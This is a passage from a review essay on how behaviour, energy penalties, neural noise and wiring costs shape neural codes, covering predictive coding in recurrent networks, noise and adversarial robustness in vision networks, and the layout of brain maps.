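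Physical limits are also hard to separate from image statistics in infancy, because poor eyesight is a physical limit that acts entirely by changing the input. An MIT study reported in Neuroscience News' *Blurry Beginnings Shape Brain's Visual Pathways* trained networks first on blurry grey images, like those a newborn sees, and then on sharp colour ones. The networks developed units resembling the magnocellular and parvocellular pathways and recognised objects in a more human-like way.

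### When behaviour sets the tuning

Efficient coding treats all information as equally valuable, but animals do not. Price and Gavornik note that a frog gains more from a visual system that finds flies than from one that compresses every scene evenly. *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) describes a similar case in grasshoppers, whose auditory receptors transmit the most information when the sounds are short pieces of grasshopper song that mark the boundaries between syllables.

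A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing changes with some property of the stimulus. Salinas set out to explain why some tuning curves have a single peak and others rise or fall steadily. In the model, a few noisy sensory neurons drive many motor neurons through weighted sums, and the best tuning curves are those that let the motor neurons produce their required responses most accurately. With the same noise and stimulus probabilities, the best tuning curves had peaks when the required responses had peaks, and rose or fell steadily when the required responses did. Changing the stimulus probabilities alone never produced steadily rising or falling curves, even when Salinas allowed the curves almost any shape.

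The model cannot separate how common a stimulus is from how much errors on it matter, because p(x) multiplies the loss L(r, x) in the general formula. Making a stimulus twice as common has exactly the same effect as doubling the loss for errors on it. Salinas uses this equivalence to answer the objection that behaviour might matter only by making some stimuli more important than others. If that were so, changing the probabilities would have had the same effect as changing the behaviour, and it didn't. Behaviour mattered because it determined which responses the stimuli had to produce.

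Salinas admits that the result is less surprising once stated, because rising outputs are easiest to build from rising inputs. The required motor responses are also hypothetical, because nobody has measured their statistics. The best support comes from hearing. Humans and elephants can distinguish sounds about 1 degree apart, while mice and horses need about 30 degrees, and the distance between the ears does not explain the difference. Across 24 mammal species, the smallest angle an animal can distinguish by ear correlates at 0.92 with the width of the eye's region of sharpest vision, but at only −0.31 with the sharpness of vision. One use of hearing is to point the eyes at the source of a sound, and an animal with a wide region of sharp vision doesn't have to point them very precisely.

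## Energy budgets and predictive coding in recurrent networks

Barlow's proposal that the retina should fire less for expected inputs applies to events in time as well as patterns in space. A brain that can predict what it is about to see can suppress the expected part of the signal and use its spikes on the rest. Predictive coding is the theory that the whole cortex works this way. Higher areas predict the activity of lower areas and inhibit the part they predicted. The lower areas send up only the prediction error, the difference between their actual and predicted activity.

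Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave the theory its best-known mathematical form in 1999. In the version reviewed by N'dri, Gebhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks*, the network adjusts its activity and its weights to minimise

F = Σₗ (1 / 2σₗ²) Σᵢ (zₗᵢ − ẑₗᵢ)²

Here zₗᵢ is the activity of unit i in layer l, and ẑₗᵢ is the prediction of that activity from the layer above. The variance σₗ² makes errors count for less in layers where large errors are normal.

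Rao and Ballard built inhibitory feedback into their network by hand, and the network reproduced the way stimuli outside a V1 neuron's receptive field alter its response. Some later designs gave every prediction neuron its own error neuron. Others used separate neurons for positive and negative errors, because a firing rate can't fall below zero. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, object that there is little evidence for such distinct populations in the cortex. Building the circuit by hand also doesn't explain why a brain would have it.

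### Training a network to save energy

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether the circuit would develop without hand-wiring if a network had to save energy. They used a recurrent neural network, in which units send their outputs back to one another from one time step to the next. It had 784 units, one for each pixel of a small image of a handwritten digit. At each step t,

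pₜ = W hₜ₋₁

aₜ = xₜ + pₜ

hₜ = max(0, aₜ)

Each unit receives the brightness of its pixel in the image xₜ, plus input pₜ from the other units. The sum of these inputs is the preactivation aₜ, and the unit applies a nonlinearity to it to produce its output hₜ. Training changed only the recurrent weights W. The loss was the average absolute preactivation over all units and time steps, and the network had no other task.

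Each sequence showed ten digits in numerical order from a random starting point, with 0 following 9. The handwriting varied, so a network could learn which digit came next but not its exact strokes. Ali and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights.

The network can't change xₜ, so it can bring a preactivation to zero only by making pₜ equal to −xₜ. But pₜ depends on outputs from the previous step, so the network has to predict the next image. When it can't predict the image exactly, the best inhibition for each unit equals the median brightness of that pixel given the digits so far, because the median minimises the average absolute error.

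As this reasoning predicts, the trained networks' recurrent input on new sequences resembled a negative image of the next digit, and the image grew sharper as each sequence went on.

The units also specialised. Training pushes every preactivation towards zero, so a unit whose preactivation stays reliably away from zero probably saves energy elsewhere in the network. Ali and colleagues classed units whose preactivations were reliably away from zero at the end of a sequence as prediction units, and found 16.7 per network on average. Another 552 were error units, whose outputs changed reliably when a wrong digit interrupted the sequence.

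When the prediction units were silenced, the networks could still make a first, blurry prediction resembling the median of all the digit images, but this prediction no longer improved and energy use stopped falling as the sequence continued. Silencing the same number of other units had little effect. The first prediction seems to come from error units inhibiting one another, which takes one time step, while the route through the prediction units takes two.

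Most prediction units lay near the edges of the image, where the pixels are almost always black. A unit there can track the sequence without much disturbance from its own pixel. When Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment with colour photographs, they added spare units that received no image input, and the prediction units consistently formed among them. So the input statistics influenced which units became prediction units, although the penalty made that role useful. The photograph networks had 3,072 units but developed only 1.8 prediction units on average, and silencing these had a similar effect.

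### Why the choice of energy measure matters

Penalising the units' outputs would be an equally natural way to save energy, since output stands for firing. Ali and colleagues trained control networks with this penalty, but these networks made no sharp predictions, because the nonlinearity turns every negative preactivation into an output of zero. If a pixel has brightness 0.3, inhibition of 0.3 silences its unit, but so does inhibition of 1. The output penalty is zero in both cases, while the preactivation penalty rises from zero in the first to 0.7 in the second. Under the output penalty, a network can therefore inhibit every unit strongly without predicting which digit comes next.

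Strong inhibition also uses energy in a brain, because transmitting signals across synapses does. Ali and colleagues therefore also scored the trained networks on an energy measure that gave one third of the weight to activity and two thirds to synaptic transmission. The output-penalised networks had less activity but much more transmission, and their total was higher. This ranking held when the researchers varied the weight on activity from zero to ten times its original value.

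A second control is harder to reconcile with the paper's title. It penalised both output and large weights, balanced to bring energy use as close as possible to that of the main networks. The resulting networks were competitive on energy but still relied on broad inhibition rather than sharp predictions. The experiment therefore shows that sharp predictions follow from minimising preactivation, but not that they follow from saving energy in general.

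Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimising preactivation is equivalent to predicting the negative of the input. They argue that the division of labour between prediction and error units still emerged by itself, because the loss does not specify separate units. That seems fair for the division of labour, but prediction was already built into the loss. In terms of the general formula, the objective has no task loss L, only the penalty C.

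Preactivation is also an imperfect measure of energy because it includes only the net input. A real neuron uses energy on both excitation and inhibition, even when they cancel. Ali and colleagues argue that noise makes networks less likely to use large weights that cancel, because it makes exact cancellation unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues' spiking network raises the same issue. Each neuron has two compartments, a cell body that receives signals from the layer below and a dendrite that receives signals from the layer above. The energy penalty is the absolute difference between their voltages. The researchers interpret this difference as electrical potential energy, but they note that it compares bottom-up with top-down signals, which makes it close to a prediction error by definition.

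The researchers trained the network to classify single handwritten digits, with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced spikes and weights but raised the error rate slightly, from 1.83 to 2.41 percent. They then removed the image and fixed the output layer to a chosen digit. A simple decoder could recover a picture of that digit from the activity of the lower layers in the penalised network, but nothing specific to the digit in the control network. The penalised network's responses to expected and unexpected digits also differed more than the control network's.

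No separate error neurons developed, because each neuron made the comparison internally. Saving energy therefore doesn't always produce the division into prediction and error units that Ali and colleagues found. That division probably depends on the architecture and on how the modeller measures energy. A useful further control would be to penalise only the number of spikes, since that penalty involves no comparison between the compartments.

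### Predicting across eye movements

In Ali and colleagues' task, the digits always came in the same order, so a network needed only to track its place in the sequence. Predicting visual input across eye movements is harder. People shift their gaze about three times a second, and what they see next depends on both the scene and the movement. The brain has a copy of each movement command, called an efference copy, which it could use to predict the new view.

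Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, trained a recurrent network on 48,236 photographs of natural scenes. A model of human gaze generated seven fixation points for each scene, and the network received a square crop around each point. Shortly before each simulated eye movement, it also received the movement's direction and distance. The loss was again the average absolute preactivation, taken over the input layer and two hidden layers of 2,048 units each.

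On new photographs, the trained network inhibited its input layer in a pattern that roughly matched the next crop. A linear decoder could also read the position of the gaze within the photograph from the hidden units, with an R² of 0.91 for horizontal position and 0.93 for vertical (1 would be perfect). The input gave only the size and direction of each gaze movement, so the network had to add up successive movements to encode position.

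A few units carried most of the position code. Nortmann and colleagues silenced the 22 hidden units, out of 4,096, with the largest decoder weights. Energy use rose so much that the network did no better than one trained without efference copies. Silencing 22 randomly chosen units made no notable difference.

They also measured which view the network was inhibiting. For every moment in a sequence, they compared the network's feedback with the ideal inhibition for each crop. They then correlated the resulting table of similarities with the tables expected from a network that always inhibits the next crop and from one that always inhibits the current crop. In the intact network, the correlation with the next-crop table was 0.46. The lesion removed the network's information about where it was looking. Afterward, the correlation with the next-crop table was 0.05 and the correlation with the current-crop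 table was 0.58, so the network was now inhibiting the crop it had just received.

Networks given the same images and efference copies did not develop the position code when trained to name the objects in the scene. Nor did they develop it with a contrastive objective, which rewards similar representations for successive views of one scene and different representations for different scenes. So the input alone isn't enough to produce the code. However, neither objective does much to reward tracking gaze position. A scene contains the same objects wherever one looks, and a representation that stays constant across views should discard position. A network trained to predict the next crop with no penalty on its hidden units would be a more informative comparison. If it developed the same position code, the prediction objective would be enough to explain it without an energy constraint.

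### What has to be predictable

The penalty can produce predictions only if the input has regularities to predict. Suppose Ali and colleagues had trained their networks on digits in random order. The earlier digits would then carry no information about the next one, and the best inhibition for each pixel would be its median brightness across all digits. The network should end up with the same blurry prediction as one whose prediction units have been silenced. Ali and colleagues describe no such training, so the lower row of this table is reasoning rather than a result:

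| | Penalty on preactivation | Penalty on output |
|---|---|---|
| **Digits in order** | Sharp inhibition of the next digit | Broad inhibition |
| **Digits in random order (expected)** | Inhibition shaped like the median digit | Broad inhibition |

The digits were out of order only in the test for error units, where a single wrong digit appeared near the end of a sequence. That test shows how a network trained on ordered digits responds to an unexpected one, but not what it would have learned if it had been trained on disordered digits.

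Intermediate amounts of disorder would be more informative than complete disorder. Suppose the next digit in numerical order appears with probability q, and a random digit appears otherwise. If all examples of a digit looked alike and pixels were either black or white, the median image would be exactly the expected digit whenever q was above one half. The penalty would then favour full, sharp inhibition even when almost half the transitions were random. A penalty on squared preactivation would favour the average image instead, so inhibition would weaken gradually as q fell. The same change in the environment can therefore have different effects depending on the form of the penalty.

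Nortmann and colleagues also compared their network with four simple predictors: the average brightness of the training images, the average crop, the average crop for the current location, and a repeat of the previous crop. The network had a lower loss than all of them. They then shuffled the gaze coordinates at test time so that the efference copies no longer matched the crops. The loss rose, so the trained network was using the efference copies.

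Two further controls changed the training. One network was trained without efference copies and another on crops with 56 percent less area, and both had a higher loss than the original. The network trained on smaller crops still had a lower loss than the other controls, so the predictions didn't rely entirely on overlap between successive crops.

Of these, training without efference copies comes closest to changing the environment statistics, because it removes the information that makes the next view predictable. But the network still saw overlapping views of a single scene. Nortmann and colleagues did not train a network on crops from unrelated scenes. They also did not train one with mismatched efference copies, which would show whether the position code develops when movement commands are present but useless.

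### The cost of sending predictions

Predictions also use energy, because neurons have to fire to carry them, so predictive coding saves energy overall only if smaller errors save more than the predictions use. N'dri and colleagues say it is still debated whether predictive coding reduces energy use at all.

Boominathan and Pitkow (2021), in *Phase transitions in when feedback is useful*, worked out when feedback helps in a simple case. A higher brain area tracks a changing quantity, such as the position of a moving object, which at each step equals A times its previous value plus a random change. The closer A is to 1, the longer past values remain useful. A lower area observes the quantity with some noise, subtracts any prediction it has received, and sends the result to the higher area. Messages in both directions use energy and pick up noise. Feedback helps when it reduces the sum of that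 energy and the squared error of the higher area's estimate.

Whether a channel is worth using depends on the price of its energy multiplied by the variance of its noise, a product called its noise cost. If U is the noise cost of the upward channel, P is the average power of the tracked quantity and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the observation, then sending anything upward pays only when

(1 − A²) U / P < 1 / (1 + 1/SNR)

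With an SNR of 1, the right side is one half. If A is 0.5, the upward channel is worth using only when its noise cost is below about 0.67 times P. If A is 0.95, the limit rises to about 5.1 times P. The channel can therefore be worth using at a much higher noise cost when the world is more predictable.

The condition for sending predictions down has no such simple form, but Boominathan and Pitkow prove that it requires the downward channel to have a lower noise cost than the upward one. When the upward noise cost is near zero, sending predictions saves little energy. As it rises, feedback becomes useful. If it rises further, the higher area receives too little information to make predictions worth sending, and eventually the best strategy is to send nothing in either direction. A more predictable world widens the range in which feedback is useful.

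It isn't clear which side of this boundary the brain is on. Long-range feedback connections are excitatory, so a prediction has to pass through a second, inhibitory neuron before it can suppress anything, and this extra step adds noise. But feedback connections outnumber upward ones by about two to one, and the sparser upward connections are less able to average out their noise. The brain also uses different neurons for upward and downward signals, so it may use energy twice to transmit the same inference. Boominathan and Pitkow suggest that the brain partly compensates because excitatory neurons outnumber inhibitory ones by four to one, so a few inhibitory neurons can silence many others.

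Ali and colleagues' results partly answer the objection. Their energy measure includes the prediction units' outputs and the signals they send across synapses, so the saving that disappears when those units are silenced is what remains after subtracting the energy the units themselves use. But their model leaves out any energy use that depends on the length of connections.

Boominathan and Pitkow show that prediction saves no energy when channels are noiseless, because a message can be made arbitrarily weak without losing information. Ali and colleagues fixed the strength of the input so that their networks couldn't save energy by ignoring it. The networks' sharp predictions therefore depend on this fixed input as well as on the energy penalty and the ordered digits.

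Cancelling predictable input also weakens signals, making them easier for noise to corrupt. *Energy–Information Trade-off Induces Continuous and Discontinuous Phase Transitions in Lateral Predictive Coding* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies the trade-off between saving energy and resisting noise in networks whose units predict one another's inputs within a single layer. The best network minimises E − TS, where E is the average squared activity, S measures how distinct the outputs for slightly different inputs remain, and T sets how much this robustness matters relative to energy.

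Huang and colleagues gave every pair of units equally correlated inputs, so nothing in the environment distinguished one unit from another. At high T, the best network was equally symmetric. As energy mattered more, the connections became unequal, and in a network of five units with strongly correlated inputs, the best solution eventually jumped to two excitatory and three inhibitory units. An energy constraint can therefore give units different roles even when nothing in their input distinguishes them.

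Some of this structure doesn't reflect prediction in the ordinary sense. According to their formula, symmetry first breaks at T = 2 even when the inputs are uncorrelated and no unit can help predict another.

Because that model penalises squared activity, it can detect only correlations between pairs of inputs. Huang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Discontinuous phase transitions of feature detection in lateral predictive coding*, penalised absolute activity instead and hid one non-Gaussian feature among Gaussian background signals of the same strength. In a network of 36 units, a single unit detected the feature when T was below about 0.83 or above about 1.13. Between these values, the best network had almost no lateral connections and did not detect the feature. Detection depended on the input containing a non-Gaussian feature, on the energy measure, and on how much energy mattered relative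 to robustness.

Such networks can use little energy without being slow or densely connected. In *Response time of lateral predictive coding and benefits of modular structures*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found networks with the same minimum energy whose response times were about 97 and 1.1 times the theoretical minimum. Removing about half the connections raised energy use by less than 2 percent. However, these lateral models measure energy only by the units' activity and leave out the energy used to send messages between them, so they can't show whether prediction saves more energy than it uses.

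### Prediction without an energy penalty

If making predictions uses about as much energy as it saves, the brain may make them for another reason. Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, propose that predictions improve perception when the senses are noisy. They trained 420 recurrent networks, covering 14 noise levels and six network sizes, to recover notes from noisy versions of 700 compositions by Bach, with no penalty on energy use. Each moment of music was a list of 12 zeros and ones showing which pitches were sounding, and they added random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry.

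After training, they froze each network and fitted a linear decoder to predict the next set of notes from its activity. They compared the decoder with a simple model that predicted the next notes from a noise-free copy of the current ones. In a typical network of 64 units, the decoder beat the simple model when σ was between 0.15 and 0.4, but not at lower or higher noise levels. In roughly the same range, the network's activity also contained information about the prediction error beyond what the last two inputs provided.

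The lower limit arises because the past can hardly help when one noisy observation is nearly always enough to recover all 12 entries. If each entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of recovering them all correctly is Φ(1/(2σ))¹², where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This chance is above 99 percent at σ = 0.15 and higher still at lower noise levels. At σ = 0.4 it is about 26 percent, and Gupta and Tabas suggest that beyond this point the observations are too poor for the network to learn the structure of the music.

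Memory might explain the main result more simply than prediction. The benchmark used only the current notes, so a network that remembered a few earlier ones might also beat it. Such a memory would help with denoising and be unnecessary in near-silence, which also fits the lower limit. A benchmark with access to several past chords would separate memory from prediction. Ali and colleagues' networks provide stronger evidence in one respect, since their predictions visibly suppressed the coming input and silencing the prediction units weakened this suppression.

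Even so, the experiment makes it doubtful that predictive signals require an energy limit. Structured input, noise and a task that rewards accuracy may be enough to produce them. As with the retinal filter, the noise could come from either the world or the receptors.

Gupta and Tabas derive a prediction that could distinguish their account from the energy account. Neurons that developed under moderate noise should predict their input even when tested with clean stimuli, while neurons that developed with almost noiseless input should not, even when tested with noisy stimuli. If neurons predict their input to save energy, those that develop with clean but predictable input should also learn to predict it.

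## Neural noise and robustness in vision networks

Gupta and Tabas added noise to their networks' input, but brains also generate noise internally, including the variation between repeated responses that sets the noise ceiling. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual approximation for V1, that the variance of the spike count equals its mean. A cell that averages four spikes then has a standard deviation of two, so counts of two or six are common. Neurons near the sense organs respond far more consistently, as Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*.

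A network without noise can use any difference between its responses to cats and dogs, however small, because the same image always produces the same response. Noise makes the smallest differences unreliable, so training with noise pushes a network to rely on larger differences or to average over many units.

### What noise adds to the error

Suppose a readout estimates a target t from the activities xᵢ of several units, using weights wᵢ. Each unit also carries independent noise ηᵢ with mean zero and variance σ². The readout's error is then (Σwᵢxᵢ − t) + Σwᵢηᵢ. When we square this and average over the noise, every term that contains a single ηᵢ, or a product of two different ones, averages to zero. Each ηᵢ² averages to σ², which leaves

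E[error²] = (Σ wᵢxᵢ − t)² + σ² Σ wᵢ²

Training with this noise is equivalent to training without it but with a penalty on squared weights, much like the mild one used for AlexNet. The derivation turns a physical constraint, the noise, into an explicit penalty C.

Suppose each unit has independent noise with variance σ² = 0.25, and a readout needs the value 2x. Reading it from one unit requires a weight of 2, which adds 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 to the expected squared error. Reading it from two copies with a weight of 1 each adds only 0.5, but doubles the total activity. With n copies weighted 2/n each, the added error is 1/n. If energy use adds 0.04 to the loss for each active copy, the total loss is lowest at five copies, and if it adds 0.01, at ten. The best code therefore uses more units when noise is higher and fewer when the energy penalty is larger.

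Copies help only if their noise is independent. If both copies had identical noise, the added error would be 1.0 again. A network can also reduce the error from this kind of noise by increasing its activity. If a unit is ten times as active, its weight can be one tenth as large, which cuts the added error a hundredfold. So noise shapes a code only when something else, such as energy, limits activity.

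Cortical noise grows with activity, so the noise constraint differs less sharply from the energy constraint. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, show that a unit with activity h and Poisson-like noise adds σ²w²h to the error, so for a given weight w, a less active unit adds less error. They trained networks to compute four unrelated functions of four independent inputs. With constant noise the networks mixed the inputs, but with Poisson-like noise they split into four modules.

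### A model of V1 in front of a classifier

Much of the work on noise in vision networks concerns adversarial examples, which are images with small changes, usually invisible to people, calculated to make a network misclassify them. Doerig and colleagues argue that this weakness shows that networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision robust, but doesn't refute them as models of the brain. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from such images with their correct labels.

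Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarial training also made networks' representations more similar to those of primate V1. They then asked whether a built-in model of V1 would make a network robust without adversarial training. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting network, VOneNet, in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. VOneNet replaces the first stage of an image classifier with a fixed bank of Gabor filters matched to recordings from primates, and training changes only the later layers. The units in this first stage imitate V1's simple and complex cells, and each adds Poisson-like noise to its output.

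VOneNets withstood weak attacks better than ordinary classifiers. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing or altering any component of the front end reduced this robustness, although the altered models were still more robust than the ordinary classifier. Noise during training alone helped more than noise during testing alone. The same noise protected a network less when it came after ordinary learned filters.

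The filters can improve robustness to ordinary image corruption even without neural noise. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compared noise-free front ends and found that the benefit depended on the filters having the same spread of properties as V1 neurons.

### How noise protects a network

Dapello and colleagues investigated why noise makes vision networks more robust by examining how much the responses to one image vary. In an adversarially trained network, slightly altered versions of an image still produce similar responses in later layers. A noisy network's responses vary widely even when the image is unaltered, so its responses to a weakly altered version fall in the same region. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of responses apart, and it was less accurate when the attack altered the image less.

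The same overlap limits how much noise is useful. If an attack shifts a response by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, even an ideal observer can tell shifted from unshifted responses only 54 percent of the time. However, doubling the noise would also reduce the observer's accuracy at distinguishing two categories that were four standard deviations apart, from 98 to 84 percent. In Dapello and colleagues' experiments, more noise steadily lowered accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level.

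They found a similar result in hearing. They trained networks to recognise which of 793 words a speaker said in a two-second clip, and added noise to a simulation of the ear's output. At the best noise level, the network was only slightly less robust than an adversarially trained one.

### Whether noise only hides the errors

A serious objection to these results is that noise can make an attack fail even though harmful changes to the image exist. An attacker usually finds an adversarial example by calculating the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the network's error, then taking a small step and repeating. Noise makes the gradient different every time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these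 completely and one partially. Researchers now often check defences for five warning signs of unusable gradients, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass this checklist and still depend on them.

An attack on a noisy network is stronger if it averages the gradient over many samples of the noise at each step. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) explains why, and why the noise still gives some protection. The network draws fresh noise when it classifies the altered image, which slightly changes the best direction of attack. For a linear classifier, an attack that is 60 degrees off the best direction has to be twice as large to succeed. This protects the network against an attacker who can't predict the noise, but it isn't evidence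 that the network has learned better representations.

Dapello and colleagues averaged over eight samples when they measured accuracy under attack, and found that using more made no significant difference. Their best evidence that noise does more than disguise the gradient comes from the hearing networks. A network trained with noise was still more robust than an ordinary one when they switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. Randomness could not disguise the gradient in that case, so the improvement must come largely from what the network learned. Its response clouds also resembled those of the adversarially trained network. Leaving the noise on made the network more robust still.

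The size of the benefit is another matter. Su and Kempe tested the VOneNet front end on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They allowed attacks to change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, about 16 times the strength at which VOneNet had rivalled adversarial training, and averaged each step over ten noise samples. They also swapped the filters and removed the noise. This table gives the percentage of attacked images that each network classified correctly:

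| Front end | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| **V1-like Gabor filters** | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| **Random filters** | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| **Wavelet filters** | 24.8 | 0.04 |

The first two rows use the Poisson-like noise of VOneNet, and the wavelet row uses constant Gaussian noise. An adversarially trained network scored 31.5 percent, and a classifier that ignored the image would score about 10 percent. The V1 front end therefore gave little protection against attacks of this strength, and none without both the filters and the noise. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) similarly found that randomness made a retina-inspired model more robust but didn't help two conventional defences that preprocess the image.

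The wavelet filters did better than the V1 model, although nobody had fitted them to monkey data. They are still localised waves much like Gabor filters, so the result is evidence more against the need for biological detail than against V1-like filters in general. With the wavelet filters, however, accuracy on clean images fell from 76 percent without noise to 46 percent with it.

Su and Kempe's results also show how easily a robustness test can mislead. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, found more errors in the adversarially trained network than their own attack did, lowering the network's score from 31.5 to 26.2 percent. In the noisy V1 network it found far fewer, and the score rose from 9.5 to 27.6 percent. A network can't be more robust than its score under the most successful attack, so AutoAttack must have missed many errors in the V1 network, even though the version they used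 averaged over the noise. AutoAttack's scores alone would rank the V1 network above the adversarially trained one.

### The shape of the noise

Noise in the cortex is often correlated between neurons, which the simple derivation leaves out. If two copies have equal and opposite noise, the noise cancels in a readout that adds them. More generally, training pushes a readout to ignore patterns of activity in which the noise is large. Noise should therefore help most when it varies along the patterns that a network ought to ignore. Preble and colleagues note that Praveen Venkatesh and colleagues had earlier found support for this arrangement in recordings from mouse V1.

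Preble and colleagues tested the idea in a small convolutional network that classified pictures of clothing. They measured how blurring, rotating or attacking the images changed the activity of the second layer. They then added noise to that layer with the same correlations as those changes, and retrained the later layers on clean images. They gave other networks noise with the same average variance but without those correlations.

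With correlated noise, the network classified 64 percent of motion-blurred images correctly, compared with 29 percent for equal, independent noise and 30 percent for no noise. Blurring an image doesn't use the network's gradients, so hidden gradients can't explain this result. Against one strong adversarial attack, the network scored 33 percent with correlated noise, 4 percent with independent noise and 0 percent with no noise. When the researchers compared noise with adversarial training on a weaker attack, adversarial training did better, scoring 74 percent against 57.

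Noise derived from one kind of attack also protected against others, but noise derived from motion blur gave little protection against rotation. The best shape for the noise depends on which image changes the network will encounter, so here the constraint already contains information about the environment. Preble and colleagues calculated this shape from matched pairs of clean and altered images, and how a brain could acquire it is an open question.

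### Noise in the images

Noise can also come from the world, as when snow or fog obscures an object. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, compared 20 people with eight standard networks on 800 photographs with added noise. They measured the proportion of signal an image needed for accuracy to reach 50 percent. People needed 0.255 when every pixel had independent noise and 0.315 when the noise was cloud-like, with the same power spectrum as natural images. The networks needed more signal in both cases, but unlike people, they needed more for pixel noise (0.535) than for cloud-like noise (0.446).

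After training on both kinds of noisy image, the network VGG-19 needed less signal to recognise objects than any of the 20 people. Like them, it now performed worse with the cloud-like noise. In a second experiment, its threshold for each photograph correlated with the human threshold at 0.53, compared with 0.24 for a version with extra training on clean images. The correlation between groups of people was 0.94, so the network still left much of the human pattern unexplained.

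Jang and colleagues also scanned eight people's brains while they viewed clean and noisy images. In RSA, the noise-trained network matched the scans better from its fourth layer upwards. Its first layer hardly changed during training, so the improvement doesn't come from new edge detectors.

This experiment supports Jang and colleagues' suggestion that people learn to see through noise partly by experience. It doesn't show that neural noise makes a network more like a brain, because it changed the input statistics p and added no noise to the network's units. The comparison also favoured the noise-trained network, because two thirds of the images shown in the scanner were noisy and the standard network had never learned to handle them.

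### Are robust networks more like brains?

There is good evidence that neural noise can improve robustness, although often only slightly, but much weaker evidence that it makes representations more like the brain's. VOneNet can't test whether noise makes representations more like V1's, because its designers built in V1's properties. Dapello and colleagues suggest that their noisy auditory networks learned more human-like representations, but they infer this from the networks' robustness. That inference works only if robust networks are generally more brain-like, and recent studies of adversarially trained networks have produced conflicting evidence on this.

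*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) supports the inference. Small image changes designed for robust models altered predicted brain responses in ways that fitted the known preferences of high-level visual areas, while those designed for standard models did not transfer well even to other models. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust models with recordings from V4 and IT, two higher areas of macaque visual cortex, and found that the robust models had become more like one another but matched the monkeys no better than standard models did. Both findings could be true if robust training corrects a network's response to tiny changes but not how it organises images as a whole.

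Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) directly compared robust classifiers' choices with people's in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images that one robust classifier put in one category, such as "lion", and a second put in another, such as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier's choices matched an individual person's on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the images made with it, while the majority choice of the other participants matched that person's on 85.0 to 86.8 percent.

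The average had to be near 50 percent, because one classifier in each pair was right whenever the other was wrong. Individual scores could still have differed, but none of the four classifiers did clearly better than its rivals. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the images. Their classifications matched people's 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent between one person and another. Robust models therefore share some of people's category boundaries, but they fall well short of human consistency on images chosen to expose disagreement.

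All these models became robust through adversarial training, so they can't show what neural noise does to representations. A direct test would use ordinary photographs to train networks that have no built-in filters, some with Poisson-like noise in their units and some without, and compare both groups with V1 recordings made using clean images. Repeating the training on white-noise images would show whether any gain in resemblance to V1 also depends on natural input.

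## Wiring costs and the layout of brain maps

Noise and the energy used in firing affect a neuron wherever it sits. The cost of wiring depends on position, so it is the constraint most likely to explain how the brain arranges its neurons. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes to other cells, takes up space in proportion to its length and thickness. The cell has to build and maintain the axon's membrane, and signals take longer to reach the end of a longer one. In *Less is more*, Liang, Wang and Zhou (2021) measure the energy a neuron uses to transmit spikes as its firing rate multiplied by the total length of its outgoing connections. A common measure of the wiring itself is

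C = Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them.

There are two ways to lower this sum. One is to move the neurons and keep their connections. Suppose four neurons sit in a row, one unit apart. A1 exchanges signals with A2, and B1 with B2, over connections of equal strength. In the order A1, B1, A2, B2, the two connections have a total length of 4. Reordering the neurons as A1, A2, B1, B2 reduces it to 2 without changing the computation. If cells with similar tuning exchange the most signals, placing them next to each other lowers the sum in the same way.

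The other way to reduce wiring is to keep the neurons in place and weaken or remove their long connections. This can change what the network computes, and so what it represents. It also has a limit, because signals still have to cross the network. In a ring of 100 neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, a signal needs 50 steps to reach the far side. Connecting one neuron to all the others would bring any two within two steps of each other, but most of those connections would be long. Wiring economy therefore predicts a compromise, with densely connected local groups, called modules, and a few long links between them.

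### Economical but not minimal

The wiring in real nervous systems is shorter than expected by chance, but longer than the minimum possible. In *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013) cite calculations that kept every connection and searched for positions that would shorten the wiring. Total wiring could fall to 64 percent of its actual length in macaque cortex and to 52 percent in *C. elegans*, a roundworm with some 300 neurons.

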